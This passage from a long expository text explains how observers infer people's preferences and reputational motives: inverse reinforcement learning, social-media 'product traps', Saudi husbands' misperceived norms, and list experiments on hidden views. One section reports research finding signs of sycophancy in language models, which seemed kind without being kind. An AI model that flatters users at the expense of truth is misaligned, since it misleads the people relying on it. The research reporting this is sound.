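Every fit depends on the person choosing roughly as the model predicts. Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans call a failure of this assumption misspecification, and describe on the AI Alignment Forum how it makes inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) go wrong. For example, an observer may be mistaken about what a person can do, what she knows or what she is planning.

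Some of their examples are about knowledge. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an observer who assumes she knew this will conclude that she wanted a walk. If someone takes a drug widely known to be ineffective, he may believe it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want the side effects. Hanson would add that he may be taking it because his wife brought it to him. The same mistake is possible with reputation, because a person's choice depends on the audience she thinks she has. An employee who gives generously in front of a colleague looks as though she wants to impress him, but she may not have noticed he was there.

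Reputations take years to build, so the model also has to account for long-term plans, which are harder to infer. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks predicts her behaviour correctly 99 percent of the time. A model that correctly identifies her goal but gets a few details wrong could easily do worse. Suppose a student sorts tins at a food bank every Saturday for two years because she wants a reference for medical school. Hardly anyone sees her do it, so a model with a reputation term may fit no better than one in which she enjoys the sorting. The reputation term will seem unnecessary until she gets her place at medical school and stops volunteering.

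Websites keep good records of what people do online, but usually not of what it leads to. A database might contain the student's messages arranging her Saturday shifts but not the reference. Many other data sets cover many people for a short time each, which makes it difficult to follow anyone's plan to its end. Steinhardt and Evans suggest giving extra weight to the predictions that depend most on the person's goals. For reputation, those are predictions about what people choose when the audience leaves, or after they have got what they wanted from it.

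An observer can also mistake a bad habit for a preference. In another of their examples, Alice has nine days to write a paper and leaves it until the last. After six days, a model that allows only for random mistakes assigns a very high probability to the paper mattering less to her than the effort of writing it, but a model that allows for procrastination never assigns this a high probability. Someone who puts off an anonymous donation for months, but gives as soon as a colleague holds out a collection tin, may be a procrastinator who needed a prompt. A model without procrastination would attribute the whole difference between the two cases to concern for reputation.

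Even a model that predicts a person's actions perfectly might not reveal what they value. Steinhardt and Evans describe a smoker who would go on smoking in almost any circumstances, even if a treatment that always worked were invented. That doesn't mean an assistant should offer him cigarettes. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, described earlier, covers the general case.

### Two explanations for one good deed

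Even if an observer has a correct model of how a person plans and knows exactly how often she takes each action in each situation, he can't work out her rewards without further assumptions, because choices reveal only differences in the total value of actions, including what they lead to later. Rawat and Rust explain that if an action leads to a rewarding event later, the observer can move the reward from the event to the action without changing the predicted behaviour.

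Take a woman who helps at a shelter in a small town. Helping improves her standing, and because of that a neighbour later offers her a job. Ignoring discounting, here are two accounts of what she wants:

| Account | Reward for helping | Reward for the job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She dislikes the work but wants the job | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| She loves the work and doesn't care about the job | 2 | 0 | 2 |

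Both accounts predict that she helps 88 percent of the time, and we couldn't tell them apart with any amount of data from this town. The second account adds 3 to the first account's reward when her standing rises and subtracts 3 when she uses that standing to get the job. Computer scientists call this reward shaping.

Whether the ambiguity matters depends on what the observer wants to predict. If a new bus fare lowers her reward for helping by 1, the total falls to 1 in both accounts, and both predict that she will help 73 percent of the time. But if she moves to a city where nobody will hear that she helps, the first account predicts that she will help 27 percent of the time and the second still predicts 88 percent. Rawat and Rust cite work showing that some predictions are reliable even when the inferred rewards are not. Here the prediction about the fare is reliable because the fare doesn't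 change how her actions affect her reputation.

Economists often get round the problem by assuming a reward for one action in each situation. They might set the reward for doing nothing to zero and measure the others against it. Rawat and Rust call this assumption "far from innocuous", and it can mislead when people care about their reputation. The woman who gave $5 at her door lost $3 by giving and would have lost $3.80 by refusing. An observer who sets refusing to zero will find that giving is worth $0.80 to her. He gets the difference between giving and refusing right, but concludes that the visit made her better off when it left her $3 worse off.

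A better solution is to watch the same person in two environments. Rawat and Rust describe a proof by Cao and colleagues that this determines the rewards, apart from a constant, if actions lead to sufficiently different results in the two. The small town and the city would work, because helping leads to a job in only one of them. The studies of hidden likes and private sign-up forms look for the same kind of contrast, and a model needs it too. The model also lets us apply the inferred rewards to situations that nobody has observed.

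### Status as a habit people learn

All of these models give people fixed weights and treat behaviour as the result. Cross, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) reject this in *A Generative Model of Conspicuous Consumption and Status Signaling*, arguing that status signalling is a convention people learn. On this view, a man wears a tie to work because he has seen people like him wear one, not because he has calculated what his colleagues will think.

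They tested the idea with 50 simulated shoppers, each run by a language model given a life story. Before each action, the program prompted the model to say what kind of situation the shopper was in, what kind of person the shopper was, and what such a person would do. The shoppers bid for food, gadgets, clothes and accessories for five simulated days. In one version they also went on a first date each day, where they learned one thing their partner was wearing before they talked.

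With dates, about 35 percent of purchases were status goods such as designer handbags, compared with 21 percent without them. The price of some of these goods rose steeply. For invented brands, the shares were 29 and 18 percent, so the language model's existing knowledge of famous names can't fully explain the difference. When the researchers added "influencers" who praised vintage cameras and sneered at mainstream luxury, demand for the cameras jumped.

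Cross and colleagues then stopped sellers from raising their prices. If shoppers wanted status goods because the rising price made them a better signal, demand should have fallen. Instead, status goods rose to 48 percent of purchases. This shows that rising prices weren't driving demand, but it is weaker evidence against costly signalling in general, because status goods started out more expensive than ordinary ones. Buying them could still have signalled wealth, and holding their prices down let more shoppers afford them.

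The simulation shows that imitation can produce behaviour that looks like status seeking without a reputation term in anyone's utility function. It can't show that people work this way, because the language model learned from text written by people, many of whom do care about status, and it may have reproduced the results of their calculations.

If Cross and colleagues are right about people, though, δ isn't a stable trait. An estimate made in March would reflect what someone had recently seen her friends wearing, and might be out of date by June. The two accounts also differ on what happens when an audience disappears. Someone with a reputation term should stop signalling at once, while someone who signals out of habit may continue for some time. Cross and colleagues could look for this difference by ending the dates after the third day. The result would be harder to interpret in people,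 because someone who keeps wearing a tie at home might do so out of habit or might just like ties.

The absent-audience test is therefore less decisive than it first appears. If someone continues to behave well in private, they may privately value the behaviour, or they may be following a convention that hasn't worn off yet. A longer absence is more informative because it gives the convention more time to wear off.

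### Polite language models

Researchers can seldom check an estimated motive against the truth, because they can't choose what a person wants. They can at least instruct a language model and see whether the estimated weights move in the right direction. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, using a model of polite speech that Yoon and colleagues had developed for people.

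Suppose a friend has baked a cake that deserves one star out of five, and asks how it was. The speaker chooses among eight answers, made up of four descriptions and their opposites, such as "amazing" and "not amazing". The worth of an answer is

U = informational weight × accuracy + social weight × kindness + presentational weight × impression

Accuracy is how well the friend can tell from the answer what the speaker thought of the cake. Kindness is how many stars the friend will think the cake got. Impression is how clearly the answer shows the mixture of honesty and kindness the speaker wants to be known for. In Yoon and colleagues' experiment, people who were trying to be both honest and kind about a bad cake tended to say things like "not amazing". Such answers give the friend some information while letting the speaker seem considerate.

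Murthy and colleagues asked similar questions of language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, all since superseded. When they instructed the models to be informative, the estimated informational weight rose, as it should. But when they instructed the models to make someone feel good, the presentational weight rose most, and the estimated social weight was low. In people, the presentational weight had been higher when they were trying to be informative (0.62) than when they were trying to be kind (0.44).

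Murthy and colleagues see this as a sign of sycophancy, the tendency of some language models to flatter users at the expense of the truth. In their view, the models' answers seemed kind without being especially kind. But the instruction was to make someone feel good, and it didn't mention how the speaker should come across. The estimate may therefore have counted the requested kindness as concern for appearing kind.

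Kindness and concern for image are hard to separate in this task, because a flattering answer usually raises both the friend's spirits and the speaker's reputation for being nice. The researchers checked their estimates on answers they had held back, and the average error was 0.03, against 0.06 for weights picked at random. The estimates therefore have some power to predict a model's answers, but weights that fail to separate kindness from concern for image could pass the same check. A version of the task in which the friend reads an unsigned comment card would be more revealing, because the answer could still spare her feelings but could no longer help the speaker's reputation.

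## Community preferences when everyone competes for rank

A community preference is what the members of a group want for the group. It can differ from anything an observer would get by adding up what each member does alone. For example, an observer might correctly work out why each household on a street bought its car and still be wrong about what the households want for the street, because no household could choose what everybody would drive.

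### Positional arms races

The economist Robert Frank likens competition for rank to an arms race. Two countries that both build more missiles end up no safer and with less money. Frank thinks families do something similar when they compete for houses near good schools. A father takes a more dangerous job because the extra pay lets him bid more for a house. Other parents do the same, so prices rise, and mostly the same children get into the good schools as before. On this view, laws that limit working hours or set safety standards can give workers something they want but can't get through their individual choices.

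Frank often uses an example from the economist Thomas Schelling. When ice hockey players were free to choose, they skated without helmets, partly because they could see and hear a little better, but they favoured a rule requiring everyone to wear one. An observer who watched only the games would have concluded that the players didn't think helmets were worth the trouble.

Competition for rank can also lead people to do useful things. Suppose two medical researchers work every weekend because each hopes to become head of the laboratory. Neither gets ahead, and each is worse off by 1 than if both had stayed home. But if their extra work is worth 10 to patients, ending the weekend work would do more harm than good. The researchers would vote to end it and the patients would vote to keep it, so the community's preference depends on whether it includes the patients.

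People can also leave a contest they are losing. A woman with the shabbiest car on her road can move to a road where it is the best. This raises her rank but lowers everyone else's on the new road. Moving can still help people overall if they differ in how much they care about rank, because those who don't mind a low rank can accept one in return for something else, such as the extra pay that Frank thinks low-ranking workers receive. Moving is less useful when a whole town competes for the same school places, or when leaving the group means leaving one's friends.

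So an observer who finds rivalry can't assume that the rivals want it to end. He has to find out what they would choose for everyone.

### The price of quitting alone and the price of everyone quitting

Leonardo Bursztyn, one of the economists behind the platinum card experiment, tried to do this for social media with Handel and colleagues in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), which distinguishes two ways of valuing an app. Let u(1, X) be how well off a student is if she and a share X of the people around her use the app, and u(0, X) how well off she is if they use it and she doesn't.

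value of using it, given that others do = u(1, X) − u(0, X)

value of its existence = u(1, X) − u(0, 0)

The last term, u(0, 0), is the case where nobody uses the app, and we can set it to zero. Economists usually assume that u(0, X) is zero as well, which makes the two values equal. This is reasonable for toasters, because someone without a toaster is no worse off when her neighbours buy one. But if being left out hurts, u(0, X) is negative, and a student may sensibly use an app that she wishes didn't exist. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. For the two neighbours who each bought a car to keep up with the other, the two values were 1 and −1.

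The researchers recruited American college students online in the summer of 2023. After removing people who failed attention checks or twice disagreed with what their own answers implied, they had 371 TikTok users and 336 non-users in one survey, and 235 Instagram users and 25 non-users in another. For comparison, they gave the same choices to 272 users of map apps such as Google Maps.

The researchers first found each user's price for giving up the app for four weeks while everyone else kept it. They asked whether she would quit for an amount such as $100, then lowered the offer if she agreed and raised it if she refused, until they had narrowed her price to a range of $20. They told her that one student at her university would receive a random offer, and would be invited to quit for that amount if it was above her price. This gave her a reason to answer honestly, since asking for too much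 could make her miss an offer she would have liked, and asking for too little could get her an offer that wasn't worth taking.

The researchers then described a larger study, which would go ahead if two-thirds of the students at her university signed up. She set her price again, this time supposing that the researchers had also offered the other participants money to quit. Finally, she chose whether all the participants, herself included, would quit for four weeks or carry on. If she wanted everyone to quit, the researchers offered her various sums to leave things as they were, to see how much she would turn down. If she wanted everyone to carry on, they looked for the sum that would change her mind. The other participants would get the amounts they had asked for, so she didn't have to worry about leaving them worse off.

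Bursztyn and colleagues give these averages for users. A negative value means that users would give up money to have everyone quit.

| | TikTok | Instagram | Maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price for quitting alone | $55 | $47 | $49 |
| Price for quitting when others are asked to quit too | $39 | $37 | $41 |
| Value of everyone keeping the app | −$24 | −$6 | $17 |
| Share who would rather everyone quit | 60% | 46% | 26% |

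The average TikTok user wanted $55 to quit alone but would have paid $24 to have everybody quit. These figures imply that being the only one without TikTok would leave her $79 worse off than if nobody around her had it. Students who didn't have TikTok would have paid a fairly similar amount, $65 on average, to have the users quit, and 83 percent of them would have paid something.

The Instagram result is much less certain. Its margin of error is about $14 either way, so the average user may be slightly glad that Instagram exists.

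A further doubt comes from the map apps. Their average value also fell by $32, from $49 to $17, when students chose for everyone, though hardly anyone feels left out for lacking a map app. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that some students dislike big technology companies or seeing other people on their phones. The scales may also have contributed, because a student could state a large negative value for everyone keeping the app but not for keeping it herself. If the same causes lowered the values of TikTok and Instagram by $32, removing their effect would make both averages positive, at about $8 for TikTok and $26 for Instagram.

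The fall was still $21 larger for Instagram than for Maps, with a margin of error of about $16, and larger still for TikTok. This is good evidence that the choices students make individually exaggerate how much they like social media. The evidence that the average user would be better off without it is weaker.

### Asking without money

Bursztyn and colleagues also asked people whether they would prefer to live in a world without the app. Among users, 33 percent said yes for TikTok and 57 percent for Instagram, reversing the apps' earlier order. People may have felt differently about losing an app everywhere for good than about losing it at one university for four weeks. TikTok users who preferred a world with the app would still have paid $15, on average, to have everyone at their university stop using it for the four weeks.

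Answers to another question show why it helps to put money at stake. The researchers asked users to rank three outcomes: quitting by themselves, everyone quitting and nobody quitting. A third of TikTok users ranked quitting by themselves first, although they could already do that for free. But only 8 percent had been willing to quit alone without payment when they set prices for real offers.

### Missing out and ranking high

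Someone may join an app she dislikes because she is afraid of missing out, for example on party invitations, or because she wants to rank high, for example by having more followers than her friends. These motives differ because everyone can be included at once, but she and her friends can't all have the most followers.

Among users who would have preferred a world without the app, the most common reason for staying was fear of missing out, which 76 percent gave for Instagram and 40 percent for TikTok. The researchers included in this category anyone who wanted to stay connected or who used the app because everyone else did. Most of these reasons sound more like wanting to be included than wanting to outrank others.

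The prices may also partly reflect rank. TikTok users asked for less to quit when others were quitting too, which fits a fear of missing out. But they valued having TikTok at $39 when their fellow students were leaving it, and at −$24 when everyone stayed. The average user would apparently rather be one of the few with access than share it with everybody. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that people may enjoy the status of knowing about trends that others have missed, or that they may like the videos but dislike dealing with each other on the app. Only the first explanation involves rank. The value of map apps also fell between the two cases, from $41 to $17, and being the only student with a map app brings little status, so rank can't be the whole explanation.

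Whatever the motive, an agreement to quit would be hard to keep. Even when the other participants were being asked to quit TikTok, 72 percent of users still wanted payment to do the same, so acting together would not be enough to keep these students off it. Each would be tempted to go back, just as either neighbour would be tempted to buy the better car after both had agreed not to.

Hiding like counts while everyone's friends stay on the platform is one way to separate the effects of rank and of missing out. *How do social media platforms trap users in networks* (University of New South Wales article, 2026) describes a trial between 2019 and 2021 in which Instagram hid the public count of likes "to make it less of a competition". Users felt less lonely and had fewer negative feelings, but Instagram made the change optional. An experimenter could ask students to put a value on everyone keeping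 Instagram, first with the counts visible and then with them hidden for all. A higher value with hidden counts would suggest that competition for likes was part of what they wanted to escape.

Companies can also make being left out worse. *Product market traps in social media* (2026), a policy brief by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, notes that TikTok hides comments on videos from people without an account, and that X blocks full threads. If a feature like this made life without TikTok $10 worse, the average price users would ask to quit alone would rise from $55 to $65. An observer who relied on that price would conclude that users liked the app more, although they enjoyed it no more than before.

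The brief also points out that the first people to join a platform usually benefit from its existence, because they join when they would miss little by staying off it. Their choices are therefore better evidence of the platform's own value than the choices of people who join after all their friends have.

### Luxury goods and new phones

Luxury goods are a better test of competition for rank, because people rarely need them to find out about social events. Bursztyn and colleagues surveyed 500 Americans in September 2023, of whom 31 percent had bought something from a luxury brand such as Gucci or Rolex. Of these owners, 44 percent said they would prefer to live in a world without any of the brands, as did 69 percent of people who owned none.

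An observer who saw only the owners' receipts would have concluded that all of them were glad luxury brands existed. But the survey is weaker evidence than the app experiment, because no money was at stake and it included only about 155 owners. Its question also covered all the brands together, so, as Bursztyn and colleagues note, an owner might love her Rolex but dislike the other brands enough to give it up to be rid of them. Others may think luxury wasteful or regret what they spent. Some non-owners may be envious, and an observer who excludes envy, as Harsanyi would, should give their answers less weight.

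A stronger test would use two prices, as the app experiment did. The researchers could ask an owner how much she would want to be paid to lock her watch away for a month while her colleagues wore theirs. They could then ask how much she would want, or would pay, if she and her colleagues all had to lock their watches away. If she wanted $100 to do it alone but would pay $20 for everyone to do it, most of the benefit she gets from wearing the watch would come from not being the only one without one.

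In the same survey, 91 percent of iPhone owners would have preferred Apple to release a new model every other year instead of every year, but only 8 percent wanted a world without iPhones. Although some may have been thinking of the environment, the answers suggest that people can want competition over a product to slow down without wanting the product to disappear.

### When the competition moves elsewhere

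People who give up one contest together may start another. *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) studied this possibility using a planned American ban on TikTok. In early January 2025, the ban was due to start within two weeks, and nobody knew whether the courts would stop it. The researchers asked 900 young TikTok users to set a price for giving up Instagram, YouTube or Snapchat for four weeks. Each user set one price in case the ban took effect, one in case it didn't, and one in case they alone had to quit TikTok. On average, users put the chance of a ban at 46 percent, so they had good reason to take the question seriously.

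When users imagined losing TikTok alone, about as many lowered their price for Snapchat as raised it. When they imagined a ban that took TikTok from everyone, Snapchat became more valuable. The share of users who priced Snapchat higher under a ban than when losing TikTok alone was 15.5 percentage points larger than the share who priced it lower. The gap was 25 points for Instagram and 16 for YouTube. Users expected their friends and favourite video makers to move to the other apps, and many expected to worry more about missing out there. An observer who studied only people quitting alone would have wrongly concluded that Snapchat was no substitute for TikTok.

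We can't tell from the study whether users wanted the ban, because it measured only how much they valued the other apps. But it does affect how we read the earlier experiment, since a student who votes for everyone to quit TikTok may imagine a month with less social media but end up spending it on Instagram.

Something like this may have happened at the University of Chicago in autumn 2024, when 808 undergraduates, about 11 percent of the total, joined a two-week challenge to spend no more than an hour a day on TikTok and Instagram combined. Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues had usable records for 106 of them. These students spent 32 fewer minutes a day on the two apps but 27 more on other social apps, and their total screen time rose slightly. The study had no control group, so other events that term may have contributed. Bursztyn founded the company that ran the challenge, and he and Gentzkow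 both own shares in it.

The same could happen if everyone on a street agreed to drive small cars and then began competing over kitchens. To learn whether people would like less rivalry, an observer has to offer them a change broad enough to reduce it.

### How to find out what a group wants

The method also works for other kinds of rivalry. Suppose the parents in a school class hold lavish birthday parties, and an observer wants to know whether they like this custom. He asks each parent how much she would need to be paid to hold a plain party while the others keep holding lavish ones, and the average is £150. He then asks them to choose between the present custom and a £50 limit for everyone, and finds that the average parent would pay £40 for the limit. For the average parent, being the only one with a plain party is therefore £190 worse than everyone having one.

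He should also ask about a limit on something the other families never see, such as spending on bedding. If the parents would pay for that limit too, they may just like rules or want to please him. Maps served as this kind of check in the app experiment. Where a group already votes on such limits, as hockey players did on helmets, he can observe the vote instead of asking.

He needs the parents to believe the limit could really happen, and credibility was the hardest part of the app experiment. Only about 7 percent of undergraduates at the participating universities belonged to the recruitment company's panel. No university came near the two-thirds needed for the larger study, so it never took place. Bursztyn and colleagues admit that their approach "may come close to the boundary of deception". On average, the Instagram users thought the larger study had a 45 percent chance of going ahead.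 Those who thought it more likely put a lower value on everyone keeping Instagram, −$19 compared with $4 for the rest, so disbelief probably didn't create the negative values.

Even a believable offer doesn't guarantee that people will do what they say. In the TikTok ban study, the researchers selected 55 people to give up an app for payment, and only 60 percent agreed.

The people who take part may also differ from those who don't. The students in the app experiment were mostly women, their average age was 21, and they answered during the summer holidays, when they saw less of each other in person. Only 46 percent of Instagram users who started the survey were willing to risk having to quit. Of those, 57 percent preferred a world without Instagram, compared with 39 percent of those who refused. Across both groups, the figure is about 47 percent, which is less than a majority.

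The observer also has to decide who belongs to the community. The TikTok survey's average for users and non-users together was −$43. Non-users made up nearly half of the final sample but only about a third of those who started the survey, because many users dropped out when they learned that they might have to quit TikTok. Restoring the original proportions brings the average to about −$38. Neither figure includes the students' friends at other universities or anyone who makes a living from TikTok videos.

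Even when everyone agrees on who belongs to the community, the result can depend on how the observer combines members' answers. Most Instagram users wanted everyone to keep the app, so they would have won a vote. But the minority who wanted it gone felt more strongly, and adding up the dollar amounts slightly favours switching it off. Dollar amounts also give more weight to students with money to spare, for whom $50 is a smaller sacrifice.

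## Community preferences when people hide their views

The parents in the birthday party example might tell an observer in confidence that they would pay for a £50 limit. But if they feared that the other parents would think them mean, they might defend lavish parties in public, and even vote for them at a school meeting. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification, which means expressing a preference in public that differs from one's private preference. An observer who collects such statements learns mainly what people think it is safe to say. Members of the group face the same problem when they try to learn what the others want.

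### How a norm can outlast its support

Sometimes most people in a group privately reject a norm but believe that most others accept it. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. For example, *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) cites research showing that in 1968 most white Americans greatly overestimated how many other white Americans supported racial segregation.

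Suppose a man would gain 1 unit of wellbeing if his wife took a job outside the home, but expects criticism that would lower his wellbeing by 3 units times the share of his neighbours who disapprove. If he knew that only 13 percent disapproved, he would expect to lose 0.39 and would welcome the job. If he believes that 37 percent disapprove, he expects to lose 1.11 and opposes it. When all the men on his street overestimate disapproval in this way, no wife there takes a job, so nobody sees anything that would correct the mistake. The few who do disapprove can speak freely while the rest keep quiet, so he hears mostly disapproval from his neighbours.

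The norm on this street depends on residents' mistaken beliefs about each other, so accurate information could end it. In the earlier example of two towns with opposite habits of giving, the residents' beliefs about each other were correct, so telling them the facts would have changed nothing.

### What Saudi husbands thought about women working

The 13 and 37 percent are averages from Bursztyn and colleagues' study of Saudi Arabia, where few women worked outside the home in 2017 and husbands commonly made the final decision about whether their wives did. The researchers recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh and brought them together in groups of about 30 from the same area. On average, each man knew 15 of the others. Answering anonymously on their phones, 87 percent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The men then guessed how many of the others had agreed,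 with a $20 gift card for the closest guess. The average guess was 63 percent, and 72 percent of the men guessed too low.

The researchers showed a randomly chosen half of the men the true figure for their group. Every man then chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches women with jobs. Three to five months later, the researchers phoned the men to ask whether their wives had looked for work.

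| Outcome | Not shown the figure | Shown the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Man signed his wife up for the service | 23% | 32% |
| Wife applied for a job outside the home | 6% | 16% |
| Wife had an interview for one | 1% | 6% |
| Wife had a job outside the home | 7% | 9% |

The difference in the last row could easily be chance. The researchers also had usable follow-up answers from only about three-quarters of the men, and they relied on the men's own reports of what their wives had done. The sign-ups are more reliable evidence because each man gave up a gift card to sign up. The figure raised sign-ups from 21 to 34 percent among men who had not overestimated support, and hardly changed them among men who had. We would expect this if the men were responding to the correction, although the contrast between the two groups could also be chance.

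A second experiment let women choose for themselves. A Saudi survey company offered about 300 women a day's work, either phoning people from home or interviewing them in shopping malls for 20 percent more pay. It told some of them that 82 percent of young married men in a national survey supported women working outside the home. Of the women told this, 33 percent chose the malls, compared with 18 percent of the others.

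The 87 percent had agreed only that women should be allowed to go out to work, not that they wanted their own wives to do so. Even among the men who saw the true figure, 68 percent took the gift card. Some had wives who already worked from home and may have been content with that, and others may have supported the freedom without wanting their own families to use it. An observer also can't infer what the women wanted from the men's answers.

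The men's mistake seems to have persisted because they seldom talked about the subject. In a later survey of 703 men, 59 percent said their male friends and relatives discussed it rarely or very rarely. Men who discussed it very rarely underestimated support by an average of 40 points, and those who discussed it very often by only 4. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that the mistake could also be what kept men from talking, since a man who expects disapproval has a reason to avoid the topic.

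The private answers might also be false. The true figure is below 87 percent if the men wanted to look modern to the researchers, and above it if they were afraid that a neighbour would see their phones. The researchers tested for this with a list experiment.

### Hiding an answer in a list

A list experiment estimates how many people hold a view without any of them having to admit it. The researcher randomly divides the sample into two halves. People in the first half see, say, four harmless statements, such as "I own a pet", and report how many are true of them, but not which ones. People in the second half see the same four statements and the sensitive one. Because the halves are random, both should agree with the same number of harmless statements on average, and any difference must come from the sensitive one. If the first half averages 2.1 and the second 2.4, then

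share who hold the view = 2.4 − 2.1 = 0.3

or 30 percent. If only 18 percent admit to the view when the researcher asks them directly, another 12 percent hold it but hide it.

In the Saudi national survey, men's support for women working was 80 percent in the list experiment and 82 percent when they were asked directly. This suggests that few men were telling the researchers what they wanted to hear.

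The method assumes that the sensitive statement doesn't change how people judge the harmless ones, and that people count it honestly. The second assumption is doubtful for anyone who agrees with all five statements, because answering "five" reveals that they agree with the sensitive one. Researchers therefore try to choose harmless statements that few people would all agree with at once.

Privacy also makes the estimate much less precise. Half of the sample never sees the sensitive statement, and the other half's answers to it are mixed up with answers about pets. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, give the variance of the estimate as

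variance = (π(1 − π) + 4V + 4C) / (N − 1)

Here π is the share of people who hold the view, N is the number of people surveyed, V is the variance of the harmless count, and C is the covariance between that count and holding the view. In the studies Blair and colleagues collected, V averaged 0.75 and C averaged 0.025. With those values, 2,000 people and a π of 0.3, the margin of error is about 8 points either way. If the researcher asks another 2,000 people directly, the share hiding their view, estimated at 12 percent, could be anywhere from 4 to 20 percent. With 500 people in each survey, the margin is about 16 points, so possibly nobody is hiding their view. Blair and colleagues calculate that a list experiment would typically need 28,000 people to be as precise as a direct question put to 2,000. Showing everyone two lists, with the sensitive statement on a randomly chosen one, roughly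 halves the variance of the estimate.

### Answering with the help of a coin

Another method, randomised response, gives each person an excuse for an embarrassing answer. She tosses a coin where nobody else can see it. If it lands heads, she answers the sensitive question honestly, and if it lands tails, she says "yes" regardless of the truth. Nobody who hears her say "yes" can tell whether she was answering the question or following the coin. If 30 percent of people hold the view, then 50 percent say "yes" because of the coin and another 15 percent because they mean it. The researcher subtracts 50 from the total of 65 percent and doubles the remaining 15 to get 30.

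The calculation is valid only if people follow the instructions. A "no" proves that someone doesn't hold the view, so people who toss tails may be tempted to say "no" even though they were told to say "yes". If a tenth of them do, the share who say "yes" falls to 60 percent and the estimate falls to 20 percent. If enough of them do, the estimate is negative.

Many people also don't trust the coin flip to keep their answers anonymous. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments by Coutts and Jann in which fewer than 23 percent of people trusted the method to do this, even though more than 79 percent said they had fully understood the instructions.

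### Checking answers against records

Careless answers can inflate the share of people who appear to hold an embarrassing view, so a method that finds a higher share is not necessarily getting more honest answers, although researchers often assume it is. Someone who picks a number at random averages 2 on a list of four statements and 2.5 on a list of five, so the calculation counts each careless person as half a believer. In the worked example, if only 18 percent held the view, nobody hid it and 37.5 percent of people answered at random, the list experiment would still give 30 percent. The researcher could check for careless answers by running another list whose extra statement is true of nobody, such as "I have been to the moon", which would give zero if everyone answered carefully.

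A stronger check is to compare each person's answer with a record of what she did. Bursztyn and colleagues' *Atlas* collects studies that did this. Misreporting was worst for offences. Of the Ugandan firms that had evaded tax and were asked about it directly, 85 percent denied it. In some studies, the reported figures for social security fraud and for cheating in an online game were also less than half the true ones. Smoking during pregnancy and bankruptcy were substantially underreported, but people were fairly accurate about whether they had failed a class or finished higher education.

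The errors mostly make people look better. Many offenders deny what they did, and false confessions are rare. In Norwegian election surveys covering five decades, 96 percent of answers matched the official turnout register, and most of the errors came from people who claimed to have voted but hadn't. In a 2019 experiment, 4.2 percent of people interviewed by phone overreported voting, compared with 2.8 percent of those who answered online.

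The more elaborate methods have done poorly when checked against records. Bursztyn and colleagues know of only two studies that checked list experiments against individual records, and in both a direct question was more accurate. In the Ugandan study, about 18 percent of the reports of tax evasion from the list were false, compared with 5 percent from the direct question, apparently because the task confused people. In the other, on voting, people seem to have given a plausible number without really counting. Randomised response also did poorly in many studies. Experiments by John and colleagues suggest one reason is that an elaborate precaution makes a question seem more sensitive and people more guarded.

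These records show what people did, but not what they want for their community. For example, no register shows who privately thinks that women should be free to work. A secret ballot comes closest to recording such views, but it gives only the total. Blair and colleagues describe a study in which Chou, Imai and Rosenfeld combined a list experiment about an anti-abortion measure with the known result of the vote on it, which reduced the variance of the estimates by 88 percent. This method can't be used for most norms, because they never go to a vote.

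### Thirty years of list experiments

Without records, researchers can still compare people's direct answers with estimates from a list experiment. Blair and colleagues did this for 264 list experiments from 1984 to 2017, including unpublished ones. The table gives their averages for some of the main topics, in percentage points. A minus sign means people reported the view or behaviour less often when asked directly than the list experiment implied. A later note, *Errata*, corrects some figures in the paper's text but leaves its table of averages unchanged.

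| Topic | Experiments | Average bias in direct answers | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for an authoritarian regime | 21 | +14 | 7 to 21 |
| Criticism of an authoritarian regime | 13 | −8 | −16 to 0 |
| Being offered or taking a bribe for a vote | 19 | −8 | −13 to −4 |
| Having voted | 10 | +7 | −1 to 14 |
| Racial prejudice | 9 | +4 | −2 to 9 |
| Religious prejudice | 12 | −1 | −7 to 4 |
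| Prejudice against gay people | 16 | −1 | −8 to 6 |

Researchers had usually chosen these topics because they expected people to lie about them, but the average bias was mostly below 10 percentage points. The results for prejudice surprised Blair and colleagues most, because on average about as many people admitted to prejudice when asked directly as the list experiments implied.

Blair and colleagues argue that people misreport only when four conditions hold. They must have someone in mind whose reaction matters, who could at least partly learn the answer, who would prefer a particular answer, and who could make them suffer for giving a different one. This person may be a neighbour, a police officer or the respondent herself. All four conditions are plausible when a stranger asks a Russian about the president, but less so when someone fills in an online form about her neighbours' religion,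 especially if her friends share her views.

The small averages can be partly reconciled with the *Atlas*, where many offenders denied what they had done, because the bias is measured as a share of everyone asked, not only of offenders. If 10 percent of firms evade tax and 85 percent of those deny it, only 1.5 percent of all firms admit evasion when asked directly. The bias is only 8.5 percentage points, although most of the evaders have lied. For a rare behaviour or an unpopular view, a bias below 10 points can therefore hide nearly everyone the observer is looking for.

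The averages are also too imprecise to show that people are honest. Blair and colleagues estimate that only 59 of the 264 experiments were large enough to detect a typical bias reliably, and that in 98 a direct question would probably have come closer to the truth. They say their results rule out average biases of 10 or 15 points in most cases, but not smaller ones. An average near zero could also occur if some people hide their prejudice from disapproving friends while others exaggerate it for approving ones.

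The lists may cause some of the variation between studies. In the supplement to their paper, Blair and colleagues report two Russian surveys from March 2015. Asked directly, 90 percent of people in the first survey and 88 percent in the second supported Vladimir Putin. The list experiments put his support at 46 percent and about 79 percent. The first result would mean that nearly half of his stated supporters were pretending, and the second that about a tenth were. The gap is too large to be explained by sampling error, but the surveys used different wording and different lists. In an American study by Luks and Monson, estimates of the share of people who objected to same-sex marriage ranged from 19 to 58 percent depending on the version of the list, while direct questions gave about 40 percent. An observer who runs only one list experiment can't know where in such a range his estimate falls.

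### How well people correct for it themselves

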